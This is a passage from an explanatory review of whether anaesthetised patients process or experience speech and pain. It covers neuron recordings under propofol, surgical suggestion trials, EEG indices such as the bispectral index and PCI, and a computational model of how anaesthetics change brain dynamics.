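The podcast experiment is harder to dismiss. The team recorded 375 neurons in four patients and represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. They used these numbers to predict how strongly each neuron would fire, and tested the predictions on words they hadn't used to build the model. For comparison, they recorded 356 neurons in ten awake epilepsy patients listening to the same podcasts. Three of the ten also took part in the surgical experiment. The table shows how many neurons tracked each property of the words at a significance threshold of 0.01.

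| Property of the word | Under propofol | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| How common it is | 98% | 87% |
| Its meaning | 78% | 62% |
| How unexpected it is in context | 57% | 56% |

The team used a different kind of electrode in the awake patients, so the higher figures under propofol don't show that anaesthetised neurons process words better. The effects are widespread but mostly small. The average correlation between a neuron's firing and the unexpectedness of a word was 0.06 under propofol and 0.04 in awake patients. In response to concern about the small effects, Sheth's team said that individual neurons are noisy, and that the noise is hard to average out when each word in a story occurs in its own context.

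One referee worried that the neurons might be responding to the sound of speech rather than its meaning. If speakers tend to pause for longer after nouns than after verbs, a neuron sensitive to pauses would appear to distinguish the two. The neurons' activity did closely track word length. The recordings from awake patients don't rule this out, because those patients heard the same pauses. A better control would be a podcast in a language the patient doesn't know. If the neurons still seemed to distinguish nouns from verbs, they would probably be responding to sound.

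The neurons' firing during one word carried information about the next few. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* quotes Sheth as saying that the brain seems to anticipate what comes next in a story, but the team accepts that the result doesn't necessarily show active prediction. Words come in regular sequences, so a neuron that responded only to "knife" would also carry information about a "fork" two words later, without predicting anything. An earlier draft of the paper reported that future words were easier to decode under anaesthesia than in waking, which one referee called a red flag. When the researchers compared the two groups word by word, they found no significant difference.

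### Sounds that fade beyond the auditory cortex

For word meanings to reach the hippocampus, other parts of the cortex presumably have to process the sounds first. Krom, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex*, found that much of this processing fails under propofol. They studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Just before surgeons removed the electrodes, the team slowly raised the propofol dose while playing clicks at 40 per second and, in most sessions, words. Patients were asked to press a button when they heard a target sound. The team compared brain responses while patients were awake with those in the first minutes after they stopped pressing the button.

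While the patients were awake, 66% of the 612 electrode contacts followed the clicks, including contacts in every lobe of the cortex. After the patients stopped responding, only 22% did, nearly all of them in the temporal lobe. In the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, 70% of neuronal responses to words didn't change significantly and 20% grew stronger. In a neighbouring auditory area, which the team recorded in a single session, 71% of responses weakened and none grew stronger.

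Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, found a similar pattern with a different drug, dexmedetomidine. They played vowels in groups of five. Sometimes the last vowel differed from the other four, which a listener can detect by remembering the previous fraction of a second. Sometimes the whole group broke the pattern of earlier groups, which requires remembering several seconds. Responses to an unusual group collapsed under light sedation, when patients could still answer. Once the patients stopped responding, only the auditory cortex still reacted to an odd vowel. The team saw the same changes in daytime naps and in its earlier work with propofol.

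A person can therefore lose a fairly complex response to sound while still conscious. Nourski's team also couldn't rule out that the unresponsive patients were dreaming, so a response confined to the auditory cortex may indicate disconnection from the world rather than loss of experience.

Experiments on monkeys agree with these results. Neuroscience News reports that under propofol, the response to tones and puffs of air was much weaker in the parietal cortex than in the auditory cortex. Human brain scans are less consistent. *GABAA Receptor in the Thalamic Specific Relay System* cites one study in which deep sedation with propofol abolished frontal responses during a word-memory task, and another in which auditory areas beyond the primary cortex still responded to complex sounds.

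The difference between Krom's results and Sheth's is surprising because Krom's patients were less deeply anaesthetised. Their average score on the bispectral index, an EEG scale on which lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia, was 67, while the anaesthetists in Sheth's study aimed for 45 to 60. The methods may explain the difference. Large groups of neurons have to keep precise time to follow 40 clicks a second, and they may lose that ability while signals that need less precise timing still get through. A classifier that combines the activity of many neurons can also detect a signal too faint to show up in an average. Krom's team recorded individual neurons only in auditory areas and used isolated words, so they could have missed what Sheth's team found.

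### Processing without experience, or experience wrongly ruled out

Sheth and his colleagues argue that the neurons carried information about words while the patients were unconscious, so this kind of processing doesn't require consciousness. They assume that the patients were unconscious. But awake people whose neurons behave this way usually hear and understand the story, so perhaps the patients did too, and then forgot it.

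The team suggests that anaesthesia may impair consolidation, the process that makes new memories last. On its own, this fits the view that the drugs block memory but leave experience intact.

The recordings can't decide between these explanations. Let *D* be the finding that hippocampal neurons track words, and *E* the possibility that the patient is experiencing those words. Then

odds(*E* given *D*) = odds(*E*) × P(*D* | *E*) / P(*D* | not *E*).

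Results from the awake patients suggest that P(*D* | *E*) is high. To estimate P(*D* | not *E*), researchers need people who definitely aren't experiencing the words, and nobody knows whether that is true of the anaesthetised patients. If the hippocampus tracks words whether or not the person experiences them, the two probabilities are about equal and the finding is no evidence of experience. The finding is strong evidence if the hippocampus tracks words only when the person experiences them.

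One of the referees mentioned experiments on awake people in which researchers hid pictures by flashing another image immediately afterwards or by showing a competing image to the other eye. Neurons in and around the hippocampus responded differently depending on whether the person consciously saw the picture. If the same applies to speech, these neurons' activity under propofol is a reason to take hidden experience seriously. But an unseen picture may produce too brief a signal to reach the hippocampus, while a podcast that lasts minutes might reach it without being consciously heard. Sheth's team instead compares the patients to guests at a party who monitor nearby conversations without being aware of them. That comparison isn't decisive, because a guest may faintly hear a conversation and immediately forget it.

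Any reason to think the patients didn't hear the podcast therefore has to come from elsewhere. They had received propofol at surgical doses for hours, and the team played the podcast during a pause in the operation, when there was less to rouse them than at intubation. Propofol also disrupts communication across the cortex, and Krom's results show that responses to sounds often fail to spread there even at lower doses.

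This is good evidence about patients in general but weaker evidence about these particular people, because nobody asked them to squeeze a hand. Reaching the depth monitor's target does not guarantee unconsciousness, since some patients tested with the isolated forearm technique have responded to commands at similar scores. Patients can also follow instructions without moving. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* describes a volunteer whose brain scans showed deliberate mental imagery while sedation prevented any visible response.

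Sheth's conclusion about language requires only that the patients didn't experience the podcast, so it could be true even if they were conscious. A patient might have dreamed of a beach and heard none of the podcast while her hippocampus distinguished nouns from verbs. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, because the evidence that propofol cuts people off from their surroundings is stronger than the evidence that it ends all experience. But the recordings can't show that the patients experienced nothing.

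It is more likely that the patients' brains processed the words without the patients hearing them, but mainly because of those other findings about propofol. Researchers could test this by recording from patients with a free forearm while asking them questions about the story. If the hippocampus tracked words equally well in patients who answered correctly and in patients who never answered, its activity would be a poor sign of hearing. If it tracked words only in those who answered, hidden experience would be much harder to dismiss.

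### Traces of words and suggestions after surgery

Something a patient hears during an operation might affect her later even if she can't recall it. Psychologists call this implicit memory and often test for it by measuring priming. They play a list of words during surgery, then show patients the first few letters of a word and ask for the first completion that comes to mind. If 30% of patients whose list included "guitar" completed GUI as "guitar", compared with 20% of patients who had a different list, the extra ten percentage points would be priming.

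Some studies have found priming after anaesthesia and others haven't. Sheth's team suggests that continued processing in the hippocampus could explain the positive results. But priming wouldn't show whether the patient consciously heard the word at the time. People with severe amnesia can show priming from words they consciously read and then forgot, and healthy people can show it from words flashed too briefly for them to see. A patient who shows priming after surgery may therefore have had an experience and forgotten it, or may have had none. Testing the Baylor patients afterwards would have revealed little about the recorded neurons, because the surgeon removed that tissue.

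Animal experiments suggest that the early stages of learning can survive a surgical dose of propofol. In *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, researchers exposed awake and anaesthetised rats to a new smell and looked in the olfactory cortex for Npas4, a protein that neurons make when activity triggers learning-related genes. They conclude that propofol doesn't block this genetic response. But smell signals reach the cortex without first passing through the thalamus, so they may survive anaesthesia better than sound signals do.

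*Effect of therapeutic suggestions during general anaesthesia on postoperative pain* (Nowak, Zech and colleagues, 2020) describes a German trial of 385 surgical patients at five hospitals. During the operation, half received background music and reassuring suggestions through earphones, while the others received a blank recording. According to SPS, a British medicines advice service, 63% of patients who received the suggestions needed an opioid after surgery (121 of 191), compared with 80% of the others (155 of 194), or one patient avoiding opioids for every six who received the suggestions. Median opioid use in the first 24 hours was 4.0 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent in the suggestion group, compared with 5.3 in the other group. Pain scores were about 25% lower in the suggestion group.

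Nowak and colleagues take the result as evidence that many patients perceived something during surgery, and advise staff to be careful about what they say in the operating theatre. The advice is sensible, since following it takes little effort. But the trial doesn't show that anyone understood the words. The music or the sound of a calm voice might have helped, and the blank recording had neither. A few lightly anaesthetised patients might also have heard the suggestions and accounted for part of the effect.

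To separate these possibilities, a new trial could play every patient the same music and voice, and vary only whether the suggestions are in a language the patient knows. If only the familiar language reduced pain, the patients' brains must have processed the meaning, but this wouldn't show whether the patients had consciously heard the suggestions. Neuroscience News' *Soothing Words and Music During Surgery Might Reduce Postoperative Pain* quotes a commentary that calls the original trial "very much the beginning of an important line of inquiry".

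### Responses to injury

Anaesthetised patients also continue to process harmful stimuli. In 2018, Lichtner and colleagues reported that such stimuli still activated the spinal cord and brain under deep propofol anaesthesia. This activity is called nociception, and it does not necessarily mean that the patients felt pain.

*EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia* describes a study in which surgical patients received strong electrical stimuli. By contrast, the usual brain response disappeared from these scalp recordings after propofol, whether patients received it before or after remifentanil, an opioid. The researchers doubt that pain relief explains the loss, because propofol has no lasting effect on how much pain people report. A score based on the patients' pulse still rose when the stimulus was intense, so their bodies were reacting.

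The two sets of results are compatible. Scalp electrodes can miss deep or very local activity, and earlier researchers who did find a cortical response used a stronger current (80 milliamps rather than 50). The signals may therefore have reached the brain without producing a visible EEG response, but activity on a scan doesn't prove that the patient felt the stimulus.

The presence or absence of a withdrawal reflex doesn't show whether an animal is in pain either, because the spinal cord can produce the reflex by itself. *How Is the Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Influenced by Increasing Doses of Propofol* reports that it took a stronger current to make pigs withdraw a limb as the dose of propofol rose. The threshold was about 7 milliamps in awake pigs and 31 just after intubation, when they had received a large, rapid dose. In *Modulatory role of endogenous adrenaline in propofol-related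 nociceptive responses in rats*, Gozen, Sezgin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still disagree about whether propofol relieves pain.

When the surgeon cuts into the woman having her gallbladder out, injury signals travel up her spinal cord, her heart may beat faster and part of her brain may respond. These responses don't show that she is suffering. A brain-dead organ donor's blood pressure can also rise at the incision, though almost nobody thinks the donor feels it. The woman's stillness doesn't show that she is free of pain either, since Scott Smith was in distress while curare kept him motionless, and some patients tested with the isolated forearm technique signalled pain.

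An anaesthetist can treat a patient's pain signals without first settling whether she feels anything. An opioid or a local anaesthetic reduces the body's stress response either way, and if she briefly regains consciousness, she will probably be in less pain.

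## Whether brain measurements can detect experience without a report

A reliable brain measurement of experience would settle much of the argument about anaesthesia, because it wouldn't depend on the patient moving a hand or remembering anything. Nilsen and colleagues count more than 200 EEG measures that researchers tried for this purpose in the 15 years to 2022. Anaesthetists routinely use one of these, the bispectral index, but it can fall to the level of surgical anaesthesia in people who are fully awake. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), a laboratory measure, has a much better record, but researchers calibrated it partly on sleeping and anaesthetised people whom they assumed to be unconscious.

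### How the bispectral index is computed

The monitor records the EEG from a strip of electrodes on the forehead and turns it into a number. The scale runs from 0 for a flat EEG to 100 for full wakefulness, and the recommended range for general anaesthesia is 40 to 60. The software first discards stretches spoiled by blinks and other interference, then calculates several features of the signal:

- The share of the recent recording that is nearly flat, which rises during burst suppression.
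- The power of fast waves (about 30 to 47 cycles per second) relative to slower ones (about 11 to 20).
- The bispectrum, which gives the index its name and measures how far waves of different frequencies keep a fixed timing relative to one another.

The manufacturer weighted these features to match the sedation doctors had observed in a large collection of patients and volunteers, so the index doesn't rest on any theory of experience. It keeps the exact formula secret. The index also relies on fast waves, and Halder and colleagues note that electrical signals from muscles overlap with the EEG above about 30 cycles per second. This is a weakness because relaxed forehead muscles can make the reading look like sedation.

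### How PCI is computed

PCI is based on the idea that experience needs brain activity that is both unified and varied. Researchers stimulate the cortex and measure how complex its response is. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, describes the procedure:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons beneath it fire. Researchers repeat the pulse a hundred times or more, record the response with 60 electrodes, and average the recordings.
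2. A computer model of the head estimates which points on the cortex produced the response.
3. A statistical test marks each point as active (1) or inactive (0) at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds or so. This produces a large grid of ones and zeros.
4. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm, related to the methods that shrink computer files, counts how many different pieces it needs to describe the grid.
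5. The researchers divide this count by the number expected from a random grid with the same proportion of ones.

A toy cortex of four areas, observed at four moments, illustrates the counting step. The four areas' responses, written one after another, form a string of 16 digits. The algorithm reads the string from the left and ends a piece as soon as the piece forms a sequence that hasn't already appeared in the string. Whatever remains at the end also counts as a piece.

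| Response of the four areas | String | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stay on and two stay off | 1111 1111 0000 0000 | 1, 11111110, 0000000 | 3 |
| All switch on and off together | 0110 0110 0110 0110 | 0, 1, 10, 011001100110 | 4 |
| Each follows its own course | 0110 1000 1110 0101 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010, 1 | 7 |

All three strings contain eight ones, so they differ only in their arrangement. The count is low if the response stays in one place, and also if it spreads everywhere but is the same everywhere. It is high only if many areas respond in different ways. The final score is

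PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*),

where *c* is the count, *L* is the number of digits and *H* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), with *p* the proportion of ones. For a very long random string, the score approaches 1. The formula exaggerates the scores of strings as short as these, but a real grid is far larger.

The pulse acts directly on the cortex, so the person doesn't need working senses or muscles and doesn't have to perform a task. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* gives this as the reason for using the method in people with severe brain injuries. Averaging the responses to many pulses removes activity that the pulses didn't cause, including most muscle noise. The method is slow, because a hundred pulses about two seconds apart take over three minutes.

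### The calibration of PCI

Casali's team tested PCI on 32 healthy people and 20 with brain injuries. In one volunteer, the score fell from 0.51 when awake to 0.21 in non-REM sleep. A much stronger pulse during sleep activated large areas of cortex, but the score rose only to 0.23 because those areas all responded in much the same way. The table gives the ranges for the main groups.

| Group | PCI |
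|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol, responding to a loud voice or gentle shaking | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unresponsive on midazolam, propofol or xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake after brain injury, with only reflex behaviour) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (some purposeful behaviour) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (able to communicate only with the eyes) | 0.51–0.62 |

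The two locked-in patients could barely move, but they could tell people that they were conscious, and their PCI scores matched those of healthy people who were awake. PCI therefore doesn't simply measure the ability to move.

In 2016 the Milan group that had developed PCI set a formal cutoff of 0.31 using 150 people, some awake, some dreaming or otherwise disconnected, and some classed as unconscious. The cutoff sorted all of them correctly, but the group had chosen it to fit those same people. In a fairer test, it then classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a similar result from a separate sample, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients above the cutoff.

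Four of the 11 patients in that sample who showed only reflex behaviour also scored above it. Nobody could ask these patients about their experience, so they may have been conscious without being able to show it, or PCI may have been wrong about them.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

*Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that PCI follows experience and not responsiveness. The researchers gave each drug to six volunteers until they stopped responding to anything the researchers did, then measured PCI. After the volunteers recovered, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

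| Drug | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI unresponsive | Cortical response to the pulse | Volunteers who reported an experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | Weak, and confined to the stimulated area | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | A large wave that spread widely but varied little | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | Varied and widespread, as in waking | 6 of 6 |

The ketamine volunteers described long, vivid dreams that had a story and were unrelated to the laboratory. Four of them also hallucinated as they came round, but could tell the hallucinations apart from the earlier dream. One person given xenon sensed that they had felt something just before waking, but couldn't say what.

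All three groups were equally unresponsive, so a measure of responsiveness would have given them similar scores. Ketamine also produced some slow waves in the EEG, though far fewer than the other drugs. The PCI scores still agreed with the volunteers' later reports.

The volunteers given propofol or xenon may have forgotten their experiences. Sarasso and colleagues think this unlikely because the volunteers were healthy, had received only one drug and were questioned within minutes of responding again. But Bajwa and colleagues obtained many reports of experience by waking people while propofol was still being infused, so people may forget a dream within a few minutes of recovery. Their volunteers were also more lightly sedated, though, and it is quite possible that people often dream at that level but seldom or never at the deeper one. The ketamine result is therefore good evidence that experience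 accompanies a high PCI, while the propofol and xenon results are weaker evidence that experience is absent when PCI is low.

### Volunteers who were awake and paralysed

Researchers have repeated Scott Smith's experiment with other muscle relaxants to test EEG monitors. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, three anaesthetists paralysed themselves in 2003 while connected to an early version of the bispectral monitor. Their lowest scores ranged from 9 to 64.

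In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues in Australia repeated the test with ten awake volunteers and newer monitors. Each volunteer received two muscle relaxants in turn and kept one forearm free to communicate. The index fell as low as 44 on one monitor and 47 on another, and in some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* adds that the ordinary EEG hardly changed, apart from losing the signals from muscles and eye movements. The EEG still looked like that of an awake person, so the error came from the formula used to calculate the index.

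The team later played the recordings into two competing monitors. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) reports that the Entropy monitor's main score fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The monitor also gave different scores when the team replayed the same recording. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) found that the Conox monitor's consciousness score fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials.

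The woman having her gallbladder out had received a muscle relaxant. A bispectral index of 45 would be normal for surgical anaesthesia, but it would also be within the range recorded from awake volunteers who could answer questions by moving a hand. Her anaesthetist would get better evidence from the propofol dose and the EEG waves themselves.

Researchers usually develop EEG measures by comparing ordinary waking with sedation or sleep. Halder's team pointed out that muscle activity and consciousness both differ between those states, so a measure of either could distinguish the states. They therefore used recordings of six volunteers in three conditions: awake, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep propofol sedation. A good measure of awareness should give the same result in the first two conditions and a different one in the third.

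The team divided two minutes of EEG from each condition into overlapping five-second segments. They trained a program on five of the volunteers' recordings from ordinary waking and sedation only, then tested it on the sixth volunteer's recordings from all three conditions. They repeated this with each volunteer as the test case. The table shows how often the program labelled the awake, paralysed volunteers as aware.

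| Measure | Awake, paralysed segments labelled aware |
|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the ongoing EEG | 0% |
| Power of fast (gamma) waves | 1% |
| Power of alpha waves | 93% |

The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the EEG averaged 0.84 in ordinary waking, 0.62 during awake paralysis and 0.55 under sedation. It distinguished ordinary waking from sedation almost perfectly, but most of the difference was already present with paralysis alone. The drop was largest at electrodes near major muscles. Muscle noise is irregular and compresses poorly, so it makes the EEG look more complex than brain activity alone would.

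Alpha power did much better, but with only six volunteers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Other anaesthetics also affect the alpha rhythm differently from propofol, and some patients on sevoflurane show no alpha rhythm. The team also tried 55 measures and found a few others that worked well, mostly based on waves below 20 cycles per second. After so many comparisons, those measures need testing on new people.

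Halder and colleagues didn't test PCI. They expect muscle activity to affect it less than it affects Lempel-Ziv measures of ongoing EEG, because PCI applies the same compression only to the response to the pulse. The two locked-in patients' high PCI scores support this, since the patients were awake and almost completely paralysed, but two patients are too few to settle it. Measuring PCI in awake volunteers before and after a muscle relaxant would test it more directly.

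### Responders and dreamers

Brain monitors can be tested on patients who squeeze a hand on command under real anaesthesia. *Making brain monitoring routine*, a 2026 article supporting EEG monitoring, concedes that the commercial indices predicted these responses poorly and shouldn't be used as a yes-or-no test of awareness. It defends the monitors as a guide to dose, especially for avoiding unnecessarily deep anaesthesia in older patients. That use is reasonable and doesn't require the index to detect experience.

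Responders would be hard to identify even with a fairly accurate index, because there are so few of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would respond, and that an index correctly classifies 80% of responders and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 40 responders and 190 other patients, so only about one in six flagged patients would be a responder. These accuracy figures are invented, but they show why a difference between the average scores of two groups may not help much with an individual patient.

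Bajwa and colleagues tested whether complexity measures could identify dreamers among people on the same drug at a similar level of sedation. They used a faster version of PCI, whose scores are on a different scale and can't be compared with the 0.31 cutoff. The average score fell from 54 in waking to 22 under propofol. But it was about 22 before awakenings with a reported experience and 27 before those without one. If anything, this is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

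This null result is weak for two reasons. First, only five awakenings produced a clear report of no experience, compared with 24 that produced a report of experience, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. Second, the researchers calculated each score from about ten minutes of pulses, ending a minute before they woke the volunteer. If someone dreamed for only the last 30 seconds, the score would mostly reflect a period without a dream. In an earlier sleep study, other researchers found that the brain's response to pulses just before waking differed between people who reported an experience and people who didn't, but they found no such difference for earlier pulses.

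The data were also noisier because the electrode cap moved during sedation and the coil was hard to hold in place. But timing can't explain everything, because the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the ongoing EEG in the last minute before waking didn't distinguish the two groups either (0.278 with experience and 0.270 without).

The drop in score from waking to sedation may be more important than the null result. Most of the people who gave a usable report had been having experiences, yet the average score under sedation was less than half the waking score. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't call a state unconscious just because its complexity is low. A defender of PCI could reply that the dreams were brief or faint, and that a faint experience should produce a lower score. If so, a low score alone can't distinguish a faint experience from none.

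### The circularity problem

PCI's calibration depended on knowing which people were unconscious. Nilsen and colleagues question whether anyone knows this about deep sleep or general anaesthesia. Their objection can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers class anaesthetised people as unconscious because they don't respond or later remember nothing.
2. They choose a measure and a cutoff that separate these people from people who are awake.
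3. They find that anaesthetised people score below the cutoff.
4. They conclude that the measure confirms that anaesthetised people are unconscious.

The last step adds nothing because the classification in the first step already assumed the conclusion. For example, Casali's article describes non-REM sleep, anaesthesia and the vegetative state as conditions in which consciousness was "unambiguously lost".

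If that assumption is wrong, the perfect separation between groups counts against the measure. Darracq and colleagues cite data showing that people woken from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep report no experience 77% of the time. Casali's team recorded six people in that stage. If that rate applied to each of them independently, the chance that at least one was having an experience would be 1 − 0.77⁶, or about 79%. All six scored well below the cutoff, so PCI may have missed an experience in at least one of them.

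Agreement between two measures doesn't show that either detects experience, because they may both track the depth of sedation. In *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness* (2019), Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues support their measure partly by showing that it correlates closely with PCI. But in Halder's study, the version of the spectral exponent based on fast waves changed sharply when awake volunteers were paralysed, so a measure can agree with PCI in one experiment and still be misleading in another.

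PCI's defenders have a good partial reply. They built the measure from a theory that experience requires both unity and variety, rather than searching hundreds of EEG features for one that happened to separate the groups. Ketamine dreamers and locked-in patients then scored high, and researchers could confirm their experience by asking them. None of this depends on assuming that propofol or deep sleep abolishes experience. Drugs that act in different ways also produced low scores, so the low scores aren't a peculiarity of one receptor.

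But the theory rests partly on the disputed cases. The reply also applies only to high scores, because reports are much better at confirming experience than its absence. A high PCI in an unresponsive patient is therefore a strong reason to suspect that she is conscious, but a low PCI is much weaker evidence that she isn't.

Nilsen and colleagues recommend describing a state by its similarity to waking and leaving open whether it includes experience. They also suggest trying to predict the *content* of an experience from brain activity, since a correct prediction would make a person's later report more credible. Neither approach would prove that experience was absent. They acknowledge that abandoning the word "unconscious" could weaken support for the practical tools doctors need to assess patients with brain injuries.

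### A better validation

The most useful test would compare brain activity with and without experience at a constant dose of the same drug. Researchers would wake people repeatedly, measure brain activity in the last seconds before each awakening, and ask what they had experienced. They would set the cutoff score for experience beforehand, using data from other people, and whoever classified the reports wouldn't know the scores. Darracq's team has used part of this design in non-REM sleep.

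The study would have to be large. At the rate in Bajwa's study, collecting 50 clear reports of no experience would take 520 awakenings, or 200 volunteers woken an average of 2.6 times each. PCI may also be too slow, because even the last 30 seconds before waking allow only about 15 pulses. Researchers could combine pulses from many awakenings, but that would test the measure on groups rather than individuals.

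Some people who reported no experience would have had one and forgotten it. A measure might therefore separate the two groups by tracking the ability to form memories rather than experience. Researchers could check this by blocking memory while leaving consciousness intact, as the paralysis experiments did with movement. If PCI stayed high in people talking under light midazolam sedation, including those who later remembered nothing, memory loss alone couldn't explain a low score.

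## How anaesthesia is reproduced by changing the parameters of a brain model

Researchers can choose exactly which properties of a brain model a simulated drug changes, then observe the effect on the whole system. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) made inhibitory currents last two milliseconds longer and excitatory neurons slow down more after firing. The simulated cortex switched from irregular, waking-like activity to the slow waves of deep anaesthesia. The model is much too simple to count as a brain emulation, but an anaesthetic that worked by changing an emulation's parameters would make changes of this kind.

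### The parameters of a simulated neuron

The simulated neuron has no shape, only a voltage *V*, which changes according to

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *g*(*V*₀ − *V*) + *g*Δ exp[(*V* − *V*ₜ)/Δ] + *G*ₑ(*E*ₑ − *V*) + *G*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ − *V*) − *w*.

The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back towards a resting level, *V*₀. The second grows steeply near the firing threshold, *V*ₜ, and imitates the start of a spike. Excitatory inputs open a conductance *G*ₑ, which pulls the voltage up towards *E*ₑ (0 millivolts). Inhibitory inputs open a conductance *G*ᵢ, which pulls it down towards *E*ᵢ (−80 millivolts). The last term, *w*, is an adaptation current, which builds up as the neuron fires and makes further firing harder. When the voltage passes −50 millivolts, the program counts a spike, resets the voltage to −65 millivolts and holds it there for 5 milliseconds.

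*V*, *G*ₑ, *G*ᵢ and *w* change from moment to moment. The parameters are the numbers that the modeller sets in advance. An excitatory neuron in the wake-like state has these values:

| Parameter | What it sets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | How much charge it takes to change the voltage | 200 picofarads |
| *g* | Strength of the leak | 10 nanosiemens |
| *V*₀ | Resting level | −64 millivolts |
| *V*ₜ | Firing threshold | −50 millivolts |
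| Δ | How sharply a spike begins | 2 millivolts |
| *Q*ₑ, *Q*ᵢ | Jump in conductance when an excitatory or inhibitory spike arrives | 1.5 and 5 nanosiemens |
| τₑ, τᵢ | How long that conductance takes to fade | 5 milliseconds each |
| *b* | Adaptation current added by each of the neuron's own spikes | 5 picoamps |
| τ_w | How long the adaptation current takes to fade | 500 milliseconds |

When a spike arrives at a synapse, the conductance jumps by *Q* and then decays to *Q* exp(−*t*/τ) after *t* milliseconds, so each event delivers a total of *Q* × τ. Propofol keeps inhibitory channels open longer, which Sacha and colleagues represent by raising the inhibitory decay time τᵢ from 5 to 7 milliseconds. The peak is unchanged, so each inhibitory event grows by 40%, from 5 × 5 = 25 units to 5 × 7 = 35. For drugs such as ketamine that block NMDA receptors, they cut the excitatory decay time τₑ from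 5 to 3.75 milliseconds, which shrinks each excitatory event by 25%, from 7.5 units to about 5.6.

In a neuron at −60 millivolts, ignoring the leak, one inhibitory event would lower the voltage by about 2.5 millivolts before the change and 3.5 after it. One excitatory event would raise it by about 2.3 millivolts before and 1.7 after. Each inhibitory event therefore has about 40% more effect, but the network as a whole may not receive that much more inhibition, because the inhibitory neurons may also fire less often.

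For both drugs, the whole-brain version of the model also raises *b* from 5 to 30 picoamps, which is a large change. In a neuron firing steadily ten times a second, the adaptation current averages *b* × 0.5 seconds × 10 spikes per second, so it rises from 25 to 150 picoamps. If only the leak opposed it, the resulting voltage drop would grow from 2.5 to 15 millivolts, slightly more than the distance from rest to threshold. In a busy network, the many open synapses would make both drops smaller.

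### From a patch of cortex to 68 regions

Sacha's team connected 10,000 of these neurons at random to model a patch of cortex. Eighty percent were excitatory, and each neuron received input from about 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons. The team stimulated the patch for 120 milliseconds and timed how long the activity lasted afterwards. The neurons kept one another firing when inhibitory currents were short and adaptation was weak, but the activity died away if the currents were longer or adaptation was stronger.

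To explain this, the team replaced the individual neurons with a mean-field model, a set of equations for their average firing rates. A firing rate is steady only if neurons firing at that rate give one another just enough input to keep firing at it. With τᵢ at 5 milliseconds and *b* at 5 picoamps, the equations have two stable solutions, silence and continuous activity. With τᵢ at 7 milliseconds, silence is the only stable solution.

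Slow waves appear when adaptation moves the patch back and forth across this boundary. Adaptation builds up while the neurons are active, until the active solution vanishes and they fall silent. The adaptation then decays, the active solution returns, and outside input makes the neurons fire again.

In the patch, changing one parameter was enough to produce slow waves. Lengthening the decay time of inhibition from 5 to 7 milliseconds worked with *b* held at 10 picoamps, and shortening that of excitation to 3.75 milliseconds worked with *b* held at 20. Raising *b* from 5 to 120 picoamps with both decay times unchanged, which is how the team models non-REM sleep, also worked. However, the three tests used different amounts of outside input.

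The whole-brain model covers 68 regions of the human cortex. It uses three quantities for each region, the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons and their adaptation, so 204 numbers describe the whole cortex at any moment. Excitatory connections join the regions, with strengths and delays taken from scans of human nerve fibres. The table shows the settings the team compared.

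| Simulated state | Inhibitory decay, τᵢ | Excitatory decay, τₑ | Adaptation, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-like | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 pA |
| Propofol-like | 7 ms | 5 ms | 30 pA |
| Ketamine-like | 5 ms | 3.75 ms | 30 pA |
| Sleep-like | 5 ms | 5 ms | 120 pA |

### What the simulated drugs did

All three altered settings produced slow waves across the simulated cortex. The team then made two comparisons with people, one of them on structure-function coupling, which is the extent to which brain regions whose activity fluctuates together are also connected by nerve fibres. In scans of 26 people, coupling was stronger under propofol than in waking, as though the wiring constrained activity more. Coupling was also stronger in non-REM sleep, but not under ketamine. The simulations reproduced the direction of all three results.

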